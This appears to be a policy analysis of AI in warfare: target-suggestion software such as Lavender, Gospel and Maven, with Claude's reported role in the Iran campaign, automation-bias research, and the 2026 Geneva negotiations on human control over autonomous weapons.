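States have agreed to bans they could not check. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no verification system. It bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but allows rangefinders that might blind someone by accident, and that difference is hard to see from outside, as is the difference between target lock and area search. Armies have largely kept to the protocol, but they gave up little because they had not come to depend on blinding lasers. Ukrainian and Russian commanders, by contrast, want drones that can find targets without a link to an operator.

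Landmines are a harder test because armies valued them. All five European Union members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) decided in 2025 to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no suspension clause and does not let a state leave during a war.

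Sceptics conclude that such bans last until someone needs the weapon. Russia never joined the mine treaty, so its neighbours had given up a defence that their most likely attacker kept. Nasu argued in 2021 that weapons treaties work only where states share a political interest and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its usefulness. The withdrawals from the mine treaty fit that view well. A government that gave up area search while Russia kept it would face the same choice, probably sooner.

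Supporters of bans can point out that the five debated leaving in public, notified the other parties and remained bound for the six months that the treaty requires. Parties have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines since the 1990s, so a government that changes its mind has to buy or build new ones. The great majority of members have stayed. The five also still belong to the older CCW protocol on mines, which requires armies to record minefields and, in many cases, to fence and mark them. When they left the ban under threat, these weaker rules still applied to them. The ICRC's combination of prohibitions and limits could work the same way.

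Both readings have some merit, but the second applies less well to autonomous weapons than to landmines. A state that has deleted an area-search mode can restore it with a software update, and might do so without first withdrawing from the treaty. The five governments withdrew openly at least partly because they could hardly have laid minefields along a border in secret.

A ban would have more effect on sales. An army can hide a setting, but a manufacturer that wants foreign customers has to tell them what its drone does, as STM did when it advertised the Kargu-2 for use against people. In a country that had joined the treaty and enforced it, a manufacturer could no longer openly offer such a drone. The ban would not have stopped ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, but it could keep manufacturers from routinely advertising the same mode for export.

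## Whether approving a machine's target list counts as control

In Gaza and Iran, software helped armies find thousands of targets without any weapon having to choose its own. Programs suggested people, buildings or vehicles as targets, officers approved them, and separate crews carried out the strikes, so a person made every decision, at least formally. One way to judge whether that approval amounted to control, based on the Delft philosophers' idea of tracking, is to ask whether the officer would have refused if the suggestion had been wrong. An officer who would have approved it anyway had no real influence over who was killed.

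### How data become a target list

A program that suggests people to attack learns from examples. Israeli officers have described a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that Lavender, the best known of the Israeli systems, or a tool built on the same technology uses this method. Analysts give the program data about people they already suspect of belonging to an armed group. It looks for traits these people share, then scores the rest of the population by how closely each person matches. Officers set the score above which someone becomes a potential target.

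A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, lists some of the traits, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often, according to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). The last two are weak evidence in Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people there also change phones and move repeatedly because the war has displaced them.

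The method also has no list of confirmed civilians to learn from, because the unlabeled people include both civilians and undiscovered militants. To find out how often it flags civilians, somebody has to investigate a sample of the people it has flagged.

A second Israeli system, Gospel, suggests buildings and other structures as targets. It combines the results of hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted calls, satellite pictures and social networks, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished. One algorithm searched satellite pictures for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

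### What officers alleged about Gaza

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and the Hebrew site Local Call published an account of Lavender in April 2024. It relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used such systems during the war. They alleged that Lavender had at its peak marked 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, the army checked several hundred of the names by hand and found that about 90% were affiliated with Hamas. It then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

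One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

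The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied most of this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must verify every target independently and that officers weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

Part of that denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which, according to Human Rights Watch, the head of AI at Israel's Unit 8200 presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". A program that scores people by their likeness to known militants is designed to predict who is a militant, though the military may have meant that the tool only produces leads.

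Two American newspapers later investigated and spoke to many more people. Kingsley (2024) led a New York Times team that interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems.

| Question | Allegation in +972 | Israeli military's statement | Later newspaper findings |
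|---|---|---|---|
| Whom did Lavender mark? | 37,000 people at its peak | No kill list exists; the database is not a list of people eligible for attack | Post: it scored people's likelihood of membership. Times: a database of suspects' phones and addresses, some outdated |
| How long did review take? | About 20 seconds in some cases | Analysts must verify each target; no times given | Post: from three minutes to five hours |
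| What did reviewers check? | Often only that the target was male | Whether the target meets the legal definition | Times: some units wanted to hear the person discuss their role in Hamas, others accepted a Lavender listing |
| How often was it wrong? | About 10% in a sample | No figure given | No independent figure |
| How many civilian deaths were acceptable per junior militant? | Up to 15 or 20 | An individual assessment for every strike | Times: an order of 7 October 2023 allowed officers to risk up to 20 |

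The newspapers confirm the allegation about civilian deaths most strongly, because the Times verified the military orders with officers familiar with them. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of 7 October, but said it had obeyed the law. The evidence on human review of targets is more mixed. At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of verification varied between units. Three said that in some units a Lavender listing was enough, and the military answered that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on it alone. Two of the Post's sources said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. An intelligence officer said that poorly trained soldiers sometimes used none.

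The 20-second check probably did happen, but not in every case. It could not have caught the most important mistake, which was marking a civilian man as a militant. One source told +972 that this often happened when a militant gave his phone to a son or brother.

The 10% figure is less reliable than its frequent repetition suggests. It comes from the army's own check, which outsiders have not seen. The check measured whether people were affiliated with Hamas, not whether they were lawful targets. One source said the program's training data had included civil-defence workers. The figure also applied to the threshold the army was using at the time. Another source said that on days with too few targets, the army attacked people with lower scores, a group that would normally include more civilians.

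Even if the 10 percent figure is right, a low false-alarm rate could have hidden it, as can happen with drones searching a town. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so if 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked were not militants, the program would have wrongly marked only about one non-militant in 600.

None of these accounts establishes how many of the 37,000 the air force attacked. One of +972's sources spoke of killing thousands, but another said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. +972 dates the blanket approval of Lavender's lists to about two weeks into the war. If both are right, much of that bombing came before the approval. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British think tank RUSI, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but warned that nobody could fully check the claims without access to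 the systems.

Later work has added more legal argument than new evidence about the software. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss their June 2026 paper, in which they argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law. Their account of how the system works relies partly on the same journalism. According to *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, from the Turkish state news channel TRT Haber, a newer +972 investigation reported that the army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026 and that no senior officer had stood trial.

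### How much of the harm came from the software

People made several of the decisions that killed most civilians, so even a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have saved the families of the men it identified correctly. Israel's military leadership issued the order allowing up to 20 civilian deaths at 1 p.m. on 7 October, before Lavender's lists had blanket approval. According to +972's sources, officers also chose to attack junior militants at home and to use unguided bombs on them, to save better ones for more important targets.

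The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) quotes Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, who said an army can't set a tolerable number of deaths for a whole category of targets and then assume every strike is proportionate. Her objection would apply equally if analysts had compiled the list by hand.

But the software let the army apply those rules to far more people. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, as saying that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. By its own count, the army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in 2023, about 430 a day. In 2014 it had attacked 100 to 125 a day. Officers in earlier wars had spent far longer building a case against each person, which they could not have done for tens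 of thousands of junior militants.

### Maven and Claude in the war on Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, by the White House's count, the United States had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the American company Palantir, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

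CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a platform that puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in the images. An operator can select a target, compare the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, and order the attack in the same program.

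Anthropic's model Claude was part of this platform. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the writer of a book on the project that language models can interact with analysts, help them interpret an enemy's intent and find patterns in thousands of detections. Three people familiar with the platform told the Washington Post that the platform provided real-time targeting and prioritisation in Iran, according to OODA Loop. The Decoder's summary of the Post's report says the platform suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance. There is no public information on which suggestions came from Claude and which came from the vision models or analysts, so we can't say that Claude chose the targets.

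Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and that AI could do in seconds work that took hours or days, RTÉ reported. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

The pace of strikes doesn't show how carefully anyone reviewed them. If one officer had approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours, that officer would have had about 86 seconds for each. But many officers may have shared the work, and armies usually prepare the first day of a planned campaign long before it starts. The pace in later weeks is better evidence, because by then staff had to find and approve new targets during the fighting. CSIS put that pace at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor.

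On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The strike became the main case for judging whether AI had contributed to civilian deaths. The New York Times, citing officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The site had once been part of a military base, and according to a preliminary American assessment, intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school.

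AI's role in the strike is disputed. Klare writes that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, apparently drawing on the same preliminary assessment, but also calls AI's role unclear. Officials told the Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime".

Both could be partly true. A program that relies on an outdated map will list the school as a military building, and a reviewer who checks the listing against the same map will agree, however much time they have. A recent photograph showing a playground might reveal the mistake, so a check has to use a source that the software did not.

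### What review time buys

The number of mistaken strikes depends on how many of the software's errors reviewers catch. Suppose, using invented figures, that software suggests 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers approve all 900 correct suggestions and reject half of the wrong ones, they approve 950 targets, of which 50, or about 5%, are wrong. The review has halved the number of mistakes, but 50 strikes would still hit the wrong person or building.

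Now vary the time. The table assumes that reviewers catch more mistakes when they have longer, and that each works ten hours a day.

| Time per target | Reviewers needed to finish in a day | Wrong targets rejected | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 5 | 95 | 9.5% |
| 3 minutes | 5 | 25 | 75 | 7.7% |
| 30 minutes | 50 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
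| 5 hours | 500 | 90 | 10 | 1.1% |

An army that buys faster software usually doesn't hire reviewers at the same rate. Suppose it still has 50 reviewers when the software goes from suggesting 1,000 targets a day to 10,000, so each target gets 3 minutes of review instead of 30. Suppose also that the software is as accurate as before, but the reviewers miss more of its errors because they have less time. They might then approve about ten times as many targets in total but fifteen times as many wrong ones, 750 a day instead of 50.

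The 20-second reviews in Gaza may not have resulted from a shortage of reviewers. The officer who described them did "dozens" a day. Sixty reviews of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, so there was time for longer reviews unless other duties filled the shift. Another source told +972 that it was not worth investing "manpower and time" in a junior militant.

### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers also miss mistakes because they trust the machine and don't check its suggestions enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer that warned them of problems. When the computer failed to mention a problem, students who had it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed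 it in about 65% of cases, although other instruments contradicted it.

In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published the largest test in a military setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, gave some of them advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course might make officers worse reviewers, while thorough training might make them better.

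Colin Holbrook and colleagues, also in 2024, showed participants a quick series of aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians. Participants then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot or an AI system then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers had not told them that the advice was random, but had warned them that the machine could be wrong.

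The participants in the three experiments were members of the public, not intelligence officers. They answered questions on a screen and could consult only their own memory. An analyst who can listen to a suspect's calls has a better chance of resisting a bad suggestion. But analysts also work under orders, and +972's sources described superiors shouting for more targets, a pressure the experiments did not include.

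### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Professionals have made the same mistake with a weapon they were supposed to supervise. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal was not working, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

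The British inquiry into the first incident found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. In 2005 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, criticised how automatically the Patriot operated and recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

The Patriot crews got it wrong, but they had a good reason to hurry, because a real missile would have killed them while they checked. Officers approving a list of family homes rarely face that danger, though the army may lose a target if they delay and a militant leaves home by morning. The case for fast approval is therefore weaker for most target lists than it was for the Patriot.

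### The case that software leaves more time for judgement

Defenders of AI targeting say the systems speed up the search and leave the judgement to people. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it, according to CSIS. The Israeli military told the Washington Post that compiling information more effectively makes targeting more accurate, and that its tools have reduced harm to civilians.

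Cukor's figures show why this could be true. Suppose an analyst spends 100 minutes on each target, 97 of them gathering data and 3 thinking about it. If software cuts the gathering to 7 minutes, commanders decide whether the analyst spends the other 93 minutes thinking, which makes the review far more thorough, or still thinks for 3 minutes and handles ten times as many targets.

In the cases on record, commanders mostly chose more targets. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. It also reports that in exercises about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but gives no error rates from before or after Maven was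 introduced.

Another defence is that people without software also make terrible decisions. One of +972's sources trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a fair point, and Gaza would have been dangerous for civilians if angry officers had picked every target by hand. But it supports using the software as a second opinion, and soldiers lose that benefit when they adopt its lists without checking them.

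### What records would show that people verified

An army that says humans check every target could test that claim without revealing any target. Software can record when a reviewer opened a file, how long they spent on it and which sources they opened. The most useful record would be of the reviewer opening a source that the program had not used, such as a new photograph or a call that an Arabic speaker had listened to.

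A count of rejections would also help, but it can be misread. If reviewers reject 1% of suggestions, either the software is very accurate or the reviewers approve suggestions with little scrutiny. An army could tell the difference by planting false suggestions among the real ones, with a safeguard to stop any strike on them. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary luggage. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 false suggestions, the army would have good evidence that they were checking properly, while catching only five would show that their approval was a formality.

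The last check on a target is to find out, after the strike, who was actually there. Eleven officers told the New York Times that the Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in its own reviews. It therefore had little way to learn whether its reviewers had been right to approve the targets. According to TRT Haber's summary of the newer +972 investigation, the army recorded anyone it killed as a "terrorist" if the algorithm had marked them. If so, civilians whom the software marked by mistake would appear in the army's records as correct targets.

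Responsibility also becomes hard to trace when nobody labels the machine's contribution. According to The Washington Post, intelligence reports to senior Israeli commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official said. An analyst could click through to the underlying data, but the commanders who relied on the reports could not tell which findings needed checking.

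Neither government has published figures of this kind. The Israeli reply describes what its directives require, and Cooper's statement identifies who decides. Both may be accurate, but they don't show how often officers reject a target.

### Why the Geneva talks leave these systems out

The expert group's mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons systems, which do not include programs that only suggest targets. Human Rights Watch, which wants autonomous weapons banned, agrees that Lavender and Gospel are not in this category. The Geneva drafts mention automation bias, but in rules for autonomous weapons.

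There are also practical reasons for the limit. Targeting software is hard to separate from ordinary office software, and a treaty would have to define when a searchable database becomes a system that recommends killing someone. The Israeli military already describes Lavender as simply a database. Governments also guard their intelligence methods closely, and many that would accept limits on drones would refuse to discuss how they compile target lists. Because the talks need consensus, adding the subject could halt them.

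Delegates met in Geneva from 2 to 6 March 2026, in the first days of the war on Iran. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026), written for a women's peace organisation, cites the use of Claude in that war as a reason to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons urgently. But such a treaty would not have covered Maven, and a commander could have complied with it fully while approving a target list in seconds.

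For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries in January 2026 about six military uses of AI. Public support also fell as the machine's role grew, and fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in every country. The survey took place before the war on Iran, and it asked about types of use, not about specific conditions such as a reviewer having 20 seconds per target.

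Attacks based on these programs must still comply with the law of armed conflict, including the duty to verify targets. An officer who approves an attack on a home because a database lists its owner may breach that duty, though a court would need the records of each approval to judge whether the officer had done enough. The duty to review new weapons also covers any new "means or method of warfare", which a government could read as including targeting software.

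The omission also matters for a weapons treaty. If the treaty required only that a person approve each target, an army could make an autonomous weapon lawful by having an officer press a button to approve every target it selects. For the approval to count as control, the treaty would have to specify what the officer must know and how much time and evidence the officer must have.

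## The text on human control that 128 states agreed in 2026

The Geneva talks did not cover target-list software, but they produced an agreed text on autonomous weapons. The expert group adopted its non-binding "set of elements of an instrument" in September 2026, with no objection from any of the CCW's 128 parties. The day before, Portugal reminded other delegations that they were not negotiating a treaty, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). States could later use the elements as the basis for a treaty or a political declaration, or leave them as they are.

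The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the elements for the parties a few days later. The elements define a lethal autonomous weapons system, confirm that IHL applies to it, and set out related prohibitions. They require "control and human judgment" over the use of such a system, and list measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The group worked on them for 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It finished in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, but officially on the Friday because the chair had proposed stopping the clock.

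UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The details of the adopted version below come from statements by the chair and delegates and from a summary by campaigners, rather than from the report itself. The transcripts of those statements are machine-generated and unofficial, so the exact wording of some adopted passages is uncertain.

### Three versions compared

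In den Bosch revised a "rolling text" between rounds of talks. The version of 18 December 2025 was the basis for the March session. He revised it in June, put the result into a draft report on 7 July and circulated further suggestions on 11 August, he said when opening the last session (United Nations transcript). He issued another draft on 3 September, with a day and a half of talks left.

| Point | Draft of 18 December 2025 | Draft of 7 July 2026 | Adopted version, September 2026 |
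|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | The same three functions, now in paragraph 25 | A system "capable of" those functions, with an exception for targets that personnel have picked themselves |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | A requirement of human judgement and control | "Control and human judgment" |
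| Area, time and target type | Limits on all three and on the number of engagements; use only against "military objects" | General limits kept; restriction to objects that are military by nature gone | Some measures kept, though delegates disagree about how much they offer |
| Changes a system makes to its own mission | No significant change without human intervention | Apparently kept, since it was still in the text on 4 September | Absent, according to France |
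| Weapons aimed at people | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban |

The December draft from the GGE on LAWS had the most detailed limits. It said that states "should" restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself, keep each weapon within a "defined perimeter", and use it only against "military objects". The ICRC takes "military objects" to mean objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and complained when the July draft dropped the phrase. The December draft gave no figures for these limits, and "should" made them advice, so a government that let a drone search a whole province for a day would not necessarily have broken a rule.

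The chair's August suggestions also left out the number of engagements, which Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC wanted restored. The number matters even when the area and time are fixed, because an aircraft with twenty missiles can do far more damage in the same hour over the same ground than an aircraft with two.

Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were optional. Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" could make essential safeguards optional, while Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC replied that all of the measures were necessary and already very general. After the adoption, Brazil still saw "a baseline of measures" in the text, whereas Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying judgement and control in practice. Both could be right if the final text kept the measures but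 described them in less detail.

No version included the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The December draft prohibited using these weapons to attack civilians, which IHL already prohibits with any weapon. None of the three versions would therefore have prohibited a drone that searched for enemy soldiers, if its use complied with the law. Such a drone would, however, have gone against the December draft's advice to attack only "military objects".

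### Why the words changed places

The United States had wanted to avoid the term "human control". In March 2026 its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The delegation repeated that no single threshold suits every weapon. It also argued that existing law already requires judgement where it matters, and that fixed standards would hold back armies whose enemies ignore them.

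The proposed phrase would have shifted attention from the weapon to the person using it. Suppose a commander launches a drone at enemy radars after reading the manual and checking the map, but the manual doesn't mention that the drone also attacks a certain civilian transmitter. The commander has acted in good faith and probably with care. Under a standard of control, it would also matter whether anybody could predict and limit what the drone did. The American standard is fairer to the commander, but it would do less to stop the army from issuing the drone.

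According to the chair's summary, the group did not adopt the American phrase. But over the summer "human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment". Israel preferred the new order, and its delegate said that the old phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that a person must keep controlling the system while it operates. Israel held, as it had in earlier talks, that people can exercise judgement well before the weapon strikes.

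Portugal objected that control must be human. Britain answered that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs, and that the essential thing is for human judgement to put the law into effect. Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because it was clear from the text that humans exercise the control. Italy described the result as allowing them to do so "directly or indirectly". A timer that switches a drone off after twenty minutes could therefore count as control if a person had set it for good reasons. Bangladesh worried that "indirectly" would let human involvement become remote or merely procedural.

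Singapore opposed a stronger proposal that would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate pointed out that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat. The proposal would have been impossible to meet with a drone whose link had been jammed.

On this point the ICRC partly agreed with Israel and Singapore. It told the group that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. All three could accept a drone that nobody steers. The ICRC would also require the user to be able to anticipate and limit what the drone hits, and would rule out some weapons because no user can do this.

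States also disagreed, less prominently, about which law should govern the use of the weapons. The December draft referred to "international law, in particular IHL". Bangladesh and Panama wanted to keep the broad reference because human rights law, for example, can also apply in wartime. Israel feared that it would bring in obligations from other bodies of law. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text covers IHL alone. But In den Bosch and Brazil described it as covering "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is narrower than the December wording but arguably wider than IHL. Britain had said that similar American wording matched the convention's preamble.

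### What fell out in the last two days

On Thursday 3 September, In den Bosch removed a paragraph on making and selling weapons. The December version said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a few for training and for developing countermeasures. He said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia had hoped the text would address the risk of exported weapons reaching the wrong users. The removal matters because rules on sales are easier to enforce than rules on software settings.

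Even so, many delegations were ready to accept Thursday's draft. South Korea said the group had reached its goal. Switzerland called the draft "a minimum substantive basis" and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

Human Rights Watch reports that later cuts removed references to ethical considerations, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The last four had appeared in the July draft as requirements for how an autonomous weapon operates. The December draft does not mention reliability, predictability or traceability, although Brazil complained that these words had been in every earlier version. They were both added and removed in 2026. The chair had tried to save the disputed terms on Thursday by adding explanations, because some delegations said they were not agreed terms in IHL.

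Their loss leaves a gap that is easy to see with recognition software. A drone is not demonstrably reliable if its maker cannot say how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and it is not traceable if nobody can reconstruct afterwards why it dived at the tractor. According to the chair, the adopted text still requires that people be able to understand the use and expected effects of a weapon in different circumstances. That requirement may partly overlap with what was removed, but it gives a testing team much less to measure.

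The prohibitions also became weaker. Both the December and July drafts would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The ICRC had called this provision essential in August, and it was the closest the drafts came to the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. Brazil said afterwards that the final version fell short of recognising that prohibition. Human Rights Watch describes what remains as restrictions on systems that cannot comply with IHL, which the law already forbids. Delegates disagreed about whether the text still had the two-tier structure of bans and limits that most of them wanted. France said it did, and Cuba regretted that it did not.

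The limit on how a weapon could change its own mission seems to have stayed in the text until the final evening. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a system could not significantly alter its mission without human involvement, including by learning during use. For example, if a drone found no radar in the ten square kilometres its commander had assigned, software that widened the area by itself would have broken this rule. On Friday afternoon, Türkiye was still recording its understanding that the provision left a drone free to navigate and protect itself within a mission that a person had authorised (United Nations transcript). The following week, France listed limits on such changes among the elements missing from the agreed text, along with rules on reviewing modified weapons. The December draft had included those review rules, but the United States said the group had run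 out of time on them.

Most of the late deletions cannot be matched with a particular government, because the chair took the paragraphs on human control into informal talks that left no public transcript. Those talks began on Thursday evening, and there was no formal session on Friday morning. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the United States had sought flexibility, including on human judgement. Austria blamed "a few delegations" for major last-minute changes but did not name them.

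### How the chair read paragraph 25

Delegates could use the definition to exclude weapons in at least three ways, one of which was the word "lethal". South Korea suggested mentioning lethal force in the opening sentence, while New Zealand feared that this would make the definition too narrow. The group kept a clause under which a weapon can still meet the definition when a particular use destroys objects or injures people without killing anyone.

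Some proposals would also have limited the definition by purpose, covering only weapons designed to attack without human intervention or those for which this was the main function. Ireland called the reference to design a loophole, according to a United Nations transcript. A manufacturer could have described a drone as a surveillance aircraft with an incidental attack mode.

The longest argument concerned an exception for weapons sent against targets that people had already chosen. The chair suggested the phrase "specific group of targets", while the ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". If an officer picks out a formation of ten tanks, the first phrase lets the drone decide which ones to hit. The second, as Bangladesh read it, would require a person to have chosen each tank.

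On the afternoon of 4 September, In den Bosch stated for the record that the words "is capable of" govern the paragraph's whole definition, so a weapon's purpose and primary function are irrelevant. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on those ideas. He also said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people give the weapon only a category and it determines which objects within that category to attack, the exception does not apply.

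He then asked whether anyone wished to speak. Only Türkiye did, and it began by saying that its remarks were not about paragraph 25. Because no one objected, the chair's reading has some weight, and Colombia wants future talks to build on it. But it is still a chair's statement about a non-binding text. Türkiye then called the definition merely descriptive, and the paragraph leaves room for later changes.

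### Applying it to the three cases

The drone searching for air-defence radars is the clearest case of an autonomous weapon under paragraph 25, whatever its maker calls it. Its commander has named a class of target, "air-defence radar", and the drone determines which radar to attack. Under the elements, its use would be subject to control and human judgement, but they wouldn't set the size of the area the commander marks for it to search.

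A drone that has only target lock falls outside the definition, because the pilot has chosen the tank. A drone that can also search for targets is harder to classify. That capability brings it within the definition even when the pilot marks the tank by hand, yet on that flight a person has determined the target, as the exception describes. In den Bosch said that the two sentences must be read together and consistently, but he did not address drones with both modes.

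The capability test does have an advantage for investigators, because readable code from a wreck, like the code from Zaporizhzhia, is more likely to show what a drone could do than what its operators ordered.

Time creates another difficulty. When the tank formation scatters before the swarm sent against it arrives, the officer has determined a specific group, but that judgement is out of date. Ireland argued that such a judgement becomes less dependable the longer and farther a system operates, and Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Germany, Panama, Nigeria and New Zealand showed interest. In den Bosch's recorded reading does not mention time, so the case of the scattered tanks remains as uncertain as it is under the Pentagon's directive, which uses the similar phrase "specific target group".

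Software that suggests targets to an officer remains outside the definition as long as it cannot engage anything and separate crews carry out the strikes. It could fall within the definition if an army connected it directly to its missiles. The December draft defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components, which need not be in one airframe. If the combined system could fire without approval, it would still meet a definition based on capability even if an officer approved each target. The elements do not specify how long the officer must examine a target before approving it. The December draft called on states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible" but included no way to measure success.

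### Rival verdicts

The United States was among the states most satisfied with the text. Its delegate praised the definition as flexible and clear, and said that the paragraphs on control and human judgement reflected "critical advances in our collective thinking". Washington had reason to be pleased, since the text allows control to be indirect, sets no threshold and creates no new obligation. The delegate wanted the next stage to last several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions.

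Türkiye accepted the elements as a "technical reference", on the understanding that they neither create legal obligations nor expand existing ones. It said its consent depended on this reservation and on the qualifications in the report's recommendations. Türkiye therefore reads each "must" in the text as applying only to obligations a state already has.

Austria judged the result "quite below our expectations" but still called the shared understanding "no minor feat". It wanted to start negotiating a protocol at once, arguing that more discussion would not settle what the last week had left open. Panama was harsher, regretting that the text lacked elements to protect victims. It asked the parties only to take note of the text, although the expert group had recommended endorsing it. Panama added that five days of meetings a year would be enough if states merely repeated the old mandate. In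 its report, the expert group left the decision on a new mandate to the review conference in November.

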